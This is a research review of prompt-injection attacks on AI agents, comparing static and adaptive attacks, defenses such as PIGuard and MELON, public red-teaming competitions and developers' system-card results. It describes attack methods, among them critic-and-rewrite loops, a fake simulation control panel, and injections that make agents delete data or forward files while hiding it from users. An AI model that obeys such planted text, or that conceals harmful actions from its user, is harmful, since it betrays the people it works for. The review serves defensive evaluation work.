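The fixed message does not distinguish between the GPT-5 Mini systems, while the search attack's success rates against them range from 47% to 81%. Small differences in the search columns mean little because each scenario had only one search, results vary a lot from run to run, and the Protect AI figures leave out some scenarios. But the drop from 75% to 47% with Spotlighting is larger than chance would easily produce in 80 scenarios, so the researchers' remark that prompting defenses add no robustness seems too strong for GPT-5 Mini. They expect that a larger search budget would break this model too, which is plausible but untested.

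Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defense, the median successful search for an attack took 13 queries. Spotlighting raised the median to 14 and PIGuard raised it to 46, but PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

Human participants did better than the search. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favors the participants, because many of them worked on each scenario and the search had one run. But the best participant who tried all 29 succeeded in 75% alone. Most submissions still failed. On a challenge protected by MELON, only 0.4% of submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro worked, compared with 11.1% without MELON. Even when a defense cuts the attempt-level ASR almost thirtyfold, a large group of attackers can still break it.

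These results do not extend to designs such as CaMeL. Nasr and colleagues left it out because the attack would certainly fail in most of their scenarios, where the agent plans before reading any planted text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol for testing CaMeL and other defenses that check an agent's actions. The attacker would know the policy and could try to trick the user into approving an action, or forge data-origin labels that outsiders can influence. If the defenses still held the ASR near zero, the field would have good reason for its confidence in them.

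### Other tests of the same defenses

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) broke eight defenses for agents seven months before Nasr and colleagues' paper, with an attack success rate above 50% against each. The experiments used 100 cases from InjecAgent, a static benchmark, and agents built from two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. The adaptive attacks added strings of characters chosen using the model's gradients. A detector trained to spot injections flagged 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the adapted ones against the Vicuna agent and 10% against the Llama agent.

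Zhan and colleagues gave their attacker full access to the model's internals, which nobody outside the developer has for a closed model such as GPT-5.5. They also compared adapted attacks on defended agents with unadapted attacks on undefended ones, so the results don't show how much protection each defense gave against an equally strong attack.

Later tests used attackers who could see only the agent's behavior. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign had low attack success rates under static attacks, but rates of up to 50.0% under adaptive attacks with a small Qwen model. Nasr and colleagues report much higher rates for the same three defenses, from 71% to 96%, but they used different models and attack methods.

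*AutoDojo*, which generates new injections for AgentDojo's tasks, also achieved a substantial ASR against most of the defenses that had stopped the fixed attack. In a few cases, mainly against weak defenses, its ASR was lower than the fixed attack's. AutoDojo's injections must differ from all known ones, so they may be worse where a known attack already works well. Testers should therefore try known attacks first, as a sensible attacker would.

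### Injections from real websites, before and after revision

The fixed attacks in AgentDojo may simply have been weak, since researchers wrote them. In *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, 32,187 of the benchmark's 38,675 attacked pages contain injections found on live websites. The team, at Perplexity, Purdue and Rutgers, collected pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They rewrote the rest of each page to protect privacy but left the injections unchanged.

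The adaptive test used 1,024 sampled tasks and seven agents, run in a sandbox with synthetic files, messages and private data. The first attempt used the original injection. If it failed, a critic model analyzed the agent's run to find out why, and a generator model rewrote the injection. The generator could change the injection's wording, format and position, but not the user's task or the rest of the page. The loop stopped at the first success or after 64 attempts. The table gives the share of tasks on which the attacker succeeded. An answer-only goal is to change what the agent tells the user, and a state-changing goal is to make the agent alter something, such as a file or a message.

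| Agent | Original injection | Revised, answer-only goals | Revised, state-changing goals | Revised, all goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 40.57% | 7.90% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 81.43% | 28.52% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 86.00% | 59.45% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 96.86% | 83.51% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 98.00% | 82.13% | 93.55% |
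| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 96.86% | 90.03% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 97.00% | 91.41% | 95.41% |

Results on the static attacks are a poor guide to results on the adaptive ones. The original injections succeeded about four times as often against Sonnet 5 as against GPT-5.5, but the revised injections succeeded less than half as often against Sonnet 5 as against GPT-5.5. Kimi K2 tied for second place on the original injections and came last on the revised ones. The correlation between the two rankings is about 0.33, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation, and with only seven agents that can't be distinguished from 0.

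Part of the problem is that the static scores are so low that a single task determines which model ranks first. GPT-5.5's 0.49% is five tasks out of 1,024, and the 0.59% of Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 is six.

The kind of attack goal matters as much as the choice of agent. GPT-5.5's overall 65% comes mostly from answer-only attacks, and that total depends on how many goals of each kind the testers included. A person who lets the agent send mail or edit files would care more about the 28.5% for state-changing attacks, though a false answer can also do harm, as with the deadline missing from the email summary. Users can't rely on noticing a successful attack. In a further test with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and a filter, the agent also completed the user's task in 182 of the 194 successful state-changing attacks.

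That filter, which Chen and colleagues had trained on the benchmark, allows an unusually clear comparison of fixed and adaptive results for one defense. It blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections, so it would look close to a solution on a static test. Against the adaptive attacker, it lowered the attack success rate from 78.9% to 60.4% at eight attempts and from 93.6% to 84.2% at 64. The mean number of attempts rose from about 10 to 17 (counting failures as 64). When there was no attack, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 97.9% to 91.2%.

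Chen and colleagues ran the models in their own sandbox, so the results do not describe the vendors' finished products with all safeguards on. They also left out of the adaptive test some newer models used elsewhere in the study, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

### Adapting or just trying again

BrowseSafe++ tried the original injection once, then made up to 63 more attempts with revised versions, so repetition alone could account for some of the rise in success. The formula for independent attempts gives a rough upper limit on the effect of repetition, because it overstates success when scenarios vary in difficulty. At GPT-5.5's rate of 0.49% per attempt, replaying the original injections 64 times would be expected to succeed on at most 27% of tasks, while the adaptive attacker succeeded on 65%. For Kimi K2, the limit is about 31%, compared with an observed 95%. For Sonnet 5,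 the limit is about 73%, well above the observed 31%, so the published figures don't show how much of that model's rise came from adaptation rather than repetition.

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) directly tested the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML. Their 21 scenarios include injections, data leaks and forged instructions. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker kept its memory of earlier rounds, while the defender started each round with none.

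The researchers scored the same transcripts twice, once counting only the first round and once counting all 15. With all 15 rounds counted, the attackers' success rate rose from 0.0% to 7.9% against Opus 4.6, from 0.0% to 9.5% against GPT-5.4, and from 1.0% to 16.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jain and colleagues gave a slightly higher range for the 15-round rates, 8.3% to 19.0%, in the conference abstract. Since the models, scenarios and scoring rules were the same, only the number of rounds can explain the rise. Success rates were still rising when the contests stopped at round 15.

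To separate the effect of learning from that of repetition, Jain and colleagues then gave two attackers the same limit of 15 attempts on three scenarios. Each attacker played 36 contests. The one that could see its earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13, while the one without that history won none. The sample is small, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. It suggests that nearly all the gain in these scenarios came from learning.

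The benchmark probably exaggerates the gap between scores after one round and after 15. While writing the scenarios, the researchers revised them so that attacks could emerge over several rounds, and dropping or changing scenarios where attacks succeed immediately will lower the first-round score. The defenders also had no tools and only wrote structured answers, which a program checked for a leaked secret or a forbidden decision.

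An average success rate for adaptive attacks can also hide how much a model's vulnerability varies by type of attack. In larger follow-up tests, attackers extracted a secret from Opus 4.6 in 30 of 60 contests but from GPT-5.4 in only six. Forged authority worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 60 contests and never on Opus 4.6. Whether Opus 4.6 or Gemini is safer therefore depends on which of these attacks an agent will face.

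### Are the test attackers too strong?

Anthropic argues against reading too much into adaptive results in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the report published with the model. The company agrees that static benchmarks can give a false sense of security. But it says its adaptive tests reflect "a deliberately permissive threat model", because the attacker optimizes against the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually don't know how the target is set up, and that every further attempt raises the chance of detection.

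Anthropic sells the product under test, but the argument should still be judged on its merits, and the experiments above partly answer it. How much an attacker loses by not knowing the target depends on which details he lacks. Leaving out names made little difference in the AgentDojo tests. A message that addressed the model and user by their correct names succeeded in 47.7% of pairs, and one with no names succeeded in 45.8%. Getting either name wrong cut the rate to about 23%, so an attacker who is unsure can leave them out. Knowledge of the defense matters more. The search attack beat MELON on Llama 3.3 70B in 76% of scenarios without information about how MELON works, and in 95% with it.

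Fixed attacks lose the most effectiveness when they are used against a different model from the one they were developed on. Jain and colleagues replayed, in order, the inputs from 62 successful contests. The replays worked in 67.2% of trials against the model the attacker had practiced on, but in only 11.8% against the other two models. Success also depended on the direction of transfer. Inputs developed against GPT-5.4 worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while inputs developed against Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

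Anthropic's argument is strong where attackers can't get access to the target. A company's internal agent is hard to copy because its tools and instructions are private. But an attacker can subscribe to a public browser agent and practice on it, and the victim's security staff won't see the failed attempts, though the vendor might. Anthropic's own coding test also gives the attacker less freedom than that general description suggests, because its automated attacker was optimized on earlier models and then transferred to the new ones.

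Detection during repeated attempts is an obstacle for attackers who cannot practice beforehand. When Jain and colleagues let the defender remember earlier rounds, the attack success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5%. But some attacks don't need many rounds. In BrowseSafe++, attacks against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite succeeded on 79% of tasks within eight attempts. An attacker can also put one text on a web page and wait for many agents to read it, so no single victim sees a series of suspicious attempts.

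The test attackers get information that real ones often lack. The critic in BrowseSafe++ can examine the agent's whole run, and the search by Nasr and colleagues received the filters' confidence scores. The human participants in the latter study had less information. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but nobody told them whether a defense was in place or which one it was. They still broke every scenario in the comparison.

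Adapting an attack to a defense used to require a specialist, which would have stopped most criminals, but that barrier is weakening. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* reports that AI coding assistants such as Claude Code could read a defense's code, find its hidden prompts and write attacks tailored to it. This raised the attack success rate by up to 50–60% against Data Sentinel, MELON and DRIFT. The method requires access to the defense's code, so it applies most directly to open-source defenses.

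The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, agrees with the adaptive testers on the main point, saying that real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to particular targets and defenses. The experiments above don't test this judgment by security specialists, because they measure only what attackers could do.

The evidence supports a limited version of Anthropic's objection. An ASR of 65% under adaptive attack means that an attacker with that method, budget and view of the agent can find a working attack for 65% of the tasks, not that 65% of injections on the web will work. A better attacker might succeed on more tasks, and the models that write attacks are improving along with the models that defend against them.

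An attack can also fail because the attacker is too weak. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a new training method against injections, describes an attempt to test the method with an adaptive attack generator. The generator got no useful signal about which of its candidate attacks were better, so it could not improve them. The researchers could have reported an adaptive ASR near zero, but they did not count the result as evidence of robustness and limited their claims to fixed attacks.

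### What a static score can still show

Static tests remain useful because they can show that a defense is weak without an adaptive attack. For example, a fixed, public message succeeded in 28% of scenarios against Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting. A low attack success rate on a static test rules out only this kind of obvious failure.

Fixed attacks also catch regressions well. A developer can run identical attacks before and after each change to a model or harness. If the ASR rises from 1% to 10%, something has probably broken, and the developer can see which cases changed. An adaptive attacker writes different texts each time, so its results are noisier and harder to trace to one change. Testers can also use the same fixed tasks to check how much ordinary work a defense blocks, which matters for filters like PIGuard.

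Static tests can also measure resistance to copied attacks if the copies are realistic. The injections in BrowseSafe++ mostly come from live websites, and without revision they succeeded on at most 4% of tasks with any of the seven agents. This suggests that the agents usually resist attackers who paste in text they found elsewhere. How much this resistance reduces total harm depends on how many real attackers only copy text.

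A test with fixed attacks goes out of date unless someone keeps adding new ones. Chen and colleagues sorted the injections from live websites by type of attack, position on the page and goal. They had seen 481 combinations by the end of 2025, and another 133 had appeared by September 2026. A benchmark frozen in December 2025 would contain none of the new ones. Some benchmarks stop being useful even sooner, such as ART, which drew its attacks from a public competition and is already retired.

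## Public red-teaming competitions

A public red-teaming competition offers prizes to anyone who can make an agent misbehave. Hundreds or thousands of people attack the same agents for a few weeks and revise their attacks based on the replies. The organizer records every attempt, and researchers can later replay the successful attacks on newer models. The AI security company Gray Swan ran a very large competition in spring 2025 and has since run others on indirect prompt injection.

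### How a competition produces data

The organizer first writes scenarios. In one from 2025, a user asks her calendar assistant to find an exercise event for the coming weekend. The assistant looks up local events, and the organizer leaves the description of the last event blank. Participants write that description, trying to make the assistant delete all the user's events for the year. The tools are simulated, so a successful attack deletes no real events.

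Participants don't know which model they are attacking, so a model's reputation can't influence which one they choose. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the website gave each participant different aliases for the models and listed the models alphabetically by alias, so the default choice was effectively random.

A program judges most attacks by checking the agent's tool calls, and language models judge those whose success depends on what the agent wrote. In 2025, three models voted, and a participant who disagreed could appeal to a stronger model and then to a person at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Some participants gamed the rules. One, who had to make an agent speak French against its instructions, got the automated judges to accept "week-end" repeated 100 times. The remaining errors probably inflate the count of successful attacks, because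 participants have a strong incentive to appeal wrongful rejections but none to report wrongful acceptances.

### The Agent Red Teaming competition

Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) competition ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 language models in 44 scenarios. They caused more than 62,000 policy violations, such as leaking another patient's medical records, and broke every model in every scenario.

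Andy Zou, the paper's lead author, gave somewhat different figures in a talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security* (2025).

| | Paper | Talk |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 22 models in 44 scenarios | 50 agents |
| Developers | 8 named | 10 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | more than 2 million |
| Violations | more than 62,000 | 60,000 |
| Violation rate | one in 29 attempts | one in 25 attempts |

The "50 agents" are probably the 44 scenarios rounded up, since each scenario had its own agent. The two million attempts may include some made after the competition, because Gray Swan left the website open. The talk's own totals work out to one violation in 33 attempts, not one in 25. The paper's figures are more reliable and match the model-by-model results that Gray Swan (2025) published in May.

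In those results, the attempt-level ASR ranged from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B. The scenario-level ASR was 100% for every model. Five participants each came close to that alone, tying for first place with 924 different breaks (successful attacks). If a break means one model in one scenario, the maximum was 968, and the tie suggests that all five had broken everything that counted towards the prize.

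The total includes both direct attacks by the user and indirect prompt injections. The paper gives average success rates of 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. Both rates are above the 3.5% that the totals imply, so the researchers must have calculated them on a different basis. Still, the large gap between them suggests that agents were much worse at resisting text planted in their tools' results than at resisting attacks by their own users.

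In the spring 2025 competition, the researchers found little or no relationship between a model's release date and its attack success rate (ASR). The results gave no sign that newer models were generally harder to attack.

Many attacks also worked on models other than the one they were developed against. Zou puts the transfer rate at 15% to 50%, depending on the model. Attacks that broke the more robust models tended to break the weaker ones too, and models from the same developer shared weaknesses. One template worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. Attacking a new product with such a template takes little skill, because the attacker only has to swap in a new harmful request.

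### Attacks that the user must not notice

In the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, every attack was an indirect prompt injection and had to stay hidden from the user. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models. The competition used 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that used tools such as email or shopping, 15 with coding agents, and eight with agents that operated a computer through its screen.

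Each scenario began partway through a conversation, with the agent about to read the planted text. The attacker could see the conversation so far and knew which action to cause. The agent then had one turn, in which it could make several tool calls. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored its final reply on whether it revealed the attack. In some scenarios, the attack succeeded only if the agent also gave the user a false explanation. If an agent forwarded a confidential file but told the user that it had followed an odd instruction, the attack counted as a failure.

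After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate at 0.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. The rate was 4.8% for Kimi K2 and highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Outside the four trial scenarios, participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

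The secrecy rule makes these rates lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on its reply. For Opus 4.5, only 23.7% passed the check on its reply, so its ASR of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. Concealment matters when a user could still undo the damage, but the rate of harmful action is more relevant when the action is irreversible, such as sending out a password.

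Some attacks worked across many scenarios and models with only small changes. The largest group consisted of 63 nearly identical attacks, all written by one participant, that told the agent it was inside a simulation and presented a fake control panel. Versions of this attack worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

That participant's influence was not unusual, since the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. The results therefore depend heavily on who took part. Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly constant rate against every model, which suggests participants were not running out of working attacks when the competition ended.

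### From competition to benchmark

Researchers turned ART into a benchmark by rechecking successful attacks with a stricter judge and choosing 4,700 of them, up to five for each model in each scenario. At first, with one attack per scenario, the models violated their policies in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten, the violation rate approached 100% for most models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not part of the competition.

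Scores improved quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark, probably ART, in which attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Rivals' rates were as high as 92%. Claude Mythos 5 later had what Anthropic called the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. In mid-2026, Anthropic said in its Claude Sonnet 5 system card that it would retire ART because Claude models had been near the maximum score for several releases. Sonnet 5 still did better on ART than every non-Claude model tested, so other developers' models may still have room to improve on it.

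Anthropic replaced ART with the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which it built with Gray Swan, UK AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and other developers. The benchmark's attacks come from another competition with 28 new scenarios, in which participants tried to cause irreversible harm such as deleting data or moving money. The organizers kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic reports the chance that at least one attack succeeds within 15 attempts.

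| Model | ASR within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

With a single attempt, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, 0.5% against Opus 4.8 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt on Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, about 38% of attackers would succeed within 15 attempts, rather than the observed 20%, so Sol's weaknesses are probably concentrated in some of the scenarios.

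The benchmark may not stay useful for long. Kurakin and colleagues reported in November 2026 that replayed attacks from Gray Swan's competitions had success rates below 1% against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They do not say how many attempts were allowed. In Anthropic's test, the success rate against Opus 5 would be below 1% with one attempt but above 1% with 15.

### A live competition and its archive

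In a live competition, attackers can adapt their attacks to the model being tested. The competition's archive is a static benchmark containing only the texts that worked on earlier models. A new model may resist those texts even if their writers could have broken it with a few more tries.

Kurakin and colleagues describe human red-teaming on Gray Swan's website as close to saturation. But the scores they cite come from replayed attacks, so they show only that few of the archived attacks still work. They don't measure whether people can still find new ones. The researchers' own automated attacker still broke every model they tested.

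Scores also depend on how organizers select attacks. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from their competition on all 13 models. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the 276 attacks developed against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Most of the replayed attacks had been developed against weak models, which participants had broken more often. A strong model can therefore get a very low score partly because most of the attacks were too weak to break it. The organizers reduced this problem in the IPI benchmark by choosing attacks that work on several models, but they could only choose among attacks that worked on the models of early 2026.

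Models that took part in the competition are at a disadvantage in the replay because only they face attacks developed against them. Of the 2,679 attacks, about 67 (2.5%) worked on Opus 4.5. At least half of the 44 attacks developed against it worked again, making up roughly a third or more of those successes. For this reason, Anthropic warns that the IPI scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which both took part, are not directly comparable with those of other models. A model released after the competition can also look more robust than a predecessor that took part, even if it would be just as easy to break in a live contest.

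Developers also receive many of the attacks. Gray Swan gave ART's sponsoring developers the full set, and after the later competition it gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. Developers can use these to find and fix weaknesses, but they can also tune a model to do well when the same attacks are replayed. Outsiders can't easily check for this, because Gray Swan keeps most of the attacks private to prevent misuse. It published only 95 from the later competition, all of which had worked on Qwen and on no closed model.

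Safeguards complicate comparisons between developers. Anthropic tested Claude without safeguards on the IPI benchmark, but tested competitors' models through their public services, which may include filters. Filters would have helped the competitors, so they can't explain Claude's lead. In the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, the organizers asked vendors to turn their filters off. An IPI benchmark score for GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore reflect filters that were absent when GPT-5 was tested in the competition, in which case the difference between the two scores would not measure progress.

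### Comparing one live round with the next

Repeated live competitions would avoid the problems of an aging archive. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions for this reason, especially for testing models that already resist known attacks. Dziemian and colleagues aim to hold one every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models.

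Anthropic has also hired Gray Swan to run shorter contests. In a one-week round for the Sonnet 5 system card, experts attacked anonymous models in 11 new scenarios. The attack success rate per attempt was 0.19% for both Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, 1.41% for Sonnet 4.6, 3.08% for GPT-5.5 and 6.66% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The Claude models again had no safeguards, while the others ran as their developers normally offer them.

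Putting the published live results side by side gives a confusing picture.

| Live round | Scenarios | Lowest ASR | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART, spring 2025 | 44 | 1.47% | 6.49% |
| Dziemian and colleagues, published March 2026 | 37 | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Anthropic's one-week round, 2026 | 11 | 0.19% | 14.29% |

The best model's ASR fell by a factor of almost eight, while the worst model's more than doubled. Neither change is reliable evidence of a trend, because the rules changed along with the models. ART counted direct attacks, and the next competition required secrecy. In the one-week round, each participant could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, which limits how high a weak model's ASR can go. The participants and prizes also differed.

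Comparisons within a round are much better. Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 faced the same attackers in the same scenarios during the same week, and Sonnet 5's attack success rate (ASR) was about one-seventh of Sonnet 4.6's. Most of the improvement was in coding, where the rate fell from 3.3% to 0.1%. In tool use, it fell only from 0.83% to 0.35%.

Organizers could make rounds easier to compare by including the same older model in each one. Suppose attackers broke Sonnet 4.6 in 2.8% of attempts in the next round, twice the rate in this one. If the model and its settings hadn't changed, either the new scenarios would be easier to attack or the attackers would be better, and researchers could allow for that when judging newer models. The adjustment would be rough because it assumes that stronger attackers raise every model's attack success rate by the same proportion, and because participants may already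 know tricks that work on the older model. It would also help to keep the rules and prizes the same, and to report the number of scenarios broken along with the share of attempts that succeeded.

Even a well-designed series can have gaps. Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 missed the one-week round because Anthropic had withdrawn them in response to a US export control directive. When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, it was still setting up that model's live contest, so the system card included a score from the archive but none from live attacks on the model.

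## Developers' test results from one model release to the next

AI developers can test each new model before they release it, so they can measure progress far more often than public competitions allow. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed separate adaptive tests for coding, computer use (operating a computer through its screen) and browser use, which it calls surfaces. Before that card, VentureBeat wrote, prompt injection had been "a known risk that no one quantified". Later cards kept the same division, so readers can follow each surface from model to model. The figures suggest fast progress from one release to the next, but the tests changed along with the models.

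### How Anthropic tests each surface

Anthropic tests coding and computer use with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human red-teamers. Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, also describes a browser test with 129 simulated environments that the models never see during training. Professional red-teamers supply the attacks, with ten attempts per environment. Anthropic chose environments in which the agent always encounters the planted text, so a model can't score well by never opening the page that contains it. A program checks whether each attack worked.

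The coding test is only partly adaptive. Gray Swan trains the attacker on the 40 test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged on the new one. Training on the test scenarios makes the attacker much more familiar with them than a criminal would be, which raises the attack success rate (ASR). But the attacker isn't trained against the new model, which lowers the rate. We can't tell from the published figures which effect is larger, but the replays by Jain and colleagues suggest that switching models can make attacks much less successful. In computer use, Shade optimizes its attacks directly against the test cases.

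Anthropic reports most results both with and without safeguards. In the coding and computer use tests, the safeguards are injection probes, which scan tool results for planted instructions. In the browser test, Anthropic turns on auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that reviews the agent's actions.

### The series up to July 2026

The earliest figures are for browser use. In August 2025, when Anthropic began a pilot of its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, it reported an ASR of 23.6% across 123 test cases without the extension's safeguards and 11.2% with them. Later that year, Anthropic reported an ASR of about 1% for the extension running Opus 4.5, against an attacker with 100 attempts at each environment. The two tests used different attacks, so the results don't show how much of the drop from 11.2% to about 1% came from better defenses.

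VentureBeat reported that the coding attack on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts. In computer use, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. The last two rates correspond to 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios, so Anthropic probably used the same number of computer-use scenarios in February as in July.

The July card compares four models, all using extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts. The table gives the attempt-level ASR without safeguards, with the number of broken scenarios in brackets.

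| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 31.5% (81 of 129) |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 29.7% (71 of 129) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.93% (9 of 129) |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 3.70% (11 of 129) |

In the coding tests, the attack success rate rose from 0% for Opus 4.6 to 7.03% for Opus 4.8. A stronger attacker is a likelier explanation than a coding agent that had become much easier to hijack, but the two causes can't be separated because the July table doesn't include Opus 4.6. The computer-use results look more consistent from release to release, with the rate falling from 17.8% for Opus 4.6 to 7.14% for Opus 4.8 and 0.54% for Opus 5. But with safeguards on, attackers succeeded in eight of 14 scenarios against both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and that number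 fell only with Opus 5.

Progress also varied by surface. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it described the model as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 in its vulnerability to attacks on agents. That fits the browser results, where attackers succeeded in more than half of the environments against both models, but in coding, Mythos 5's attack success rate was about one-sixteenth of Opus 4.8's. Mythos 5 also had the best result up to then on Gray Swan's outside benchmark, but a buyer could not have learned about its weakness in a browser from that result.

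Sonnet 5 came out three weeks after Mythos 5 and had by far the lowest attack success rate in browser use. Opus 5 followed in July, with four times Sonnet 5's rate in browser use but a quarter of its rate in computer use. A company that always switches to the newest model could therefore become more vulnerable to attacks in the setting it uses most.

### Attempts and scenarios give different rates of progress

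From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the share of attack attempts that succeeded in coding tests fell by a factor of more than 12, but the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded fell only from 23 to 13. Each model faced 8,000 attempts, and both measures are based on all of them.

The 0.56% success rate on Opus 5 means that about 45 attempts succeeded. If every attempt had an equal and independent chance, an attacker with 200 tries per scenario would break each one with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0056)^200, or about 67%, and would be expected to break about 27 of the 40. The attacker actually broke 13, with an average of three or four successes in each, so the weakness is concentrated in a minority of scenarios.

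The attempt-level attack success rate (ASR) is the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded, multiplied by the success rate within those scenarios. Separating the two factors shows whether the improvement came from attacks succeeding in fewer scenarios, succeeding less often within them, or both.

| | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: ASR over all attempts | 7.03% | 0.56% | 12.6 |
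| Coding: scenarios broken | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 1.8 |
| Coding: ASR within broken scenarios | 12.2% | 1.7% | 7.1 |
| Browser: ASR over all attempts | 31.5% | 3.70% | 8.5 |
| Browser: scenarios broken | 81 of 129 | 11 of 129 | 7.4 |
| Browser: ASR within broken scenarios | 50% | 43% | 1.2 |

In coding, most of the gain came from making weak scenarios harder to exploit. In scenarios where attacks succeeded, an attacker needed about eight tries on average against Opus 4.8 and almost 60 against Opus 5. That will usually stop an attacker who gets one chance, but only delay one who can keep trying. In the browser test, Anthropic stopped these attacks entirely in most of the weak scenarios, but nearly half of attempts still succeeded in the 11 that remained.

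Part of this contrast comes from the number of attempts each attacker gets. The coding attacker gets 200 tries, so it can find a weakness that works once in a hundred attempts. The browser attacker would usually miss the same weakness in its ten tries, and the scenario would count as secure.

The small number of scenarios also matters, especially in computer use, where all of the roughly 15 successful attempts on Opus 5 came from one of the 14 scenarios. If those 14 were a random sample of possible attack scenarios, the result would still be compatible with a true rate of vulnerable scenarios as high as about one in three.

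### The same models five weeks later

On September 1, Anthropic published the card for Claude Fable 5.1, which includes new figures for some of the older models. This table has the same format as the July one, and its figures are again for models with thinking on and without injection probes or auto mode.

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% (7 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.28% (2 of 110) |
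| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 2.09% (7 of 110) |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31 of 40) | 2.50% (6 of 14) | 6.04% (18 of 110) |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 2.64% (10 of 110) |

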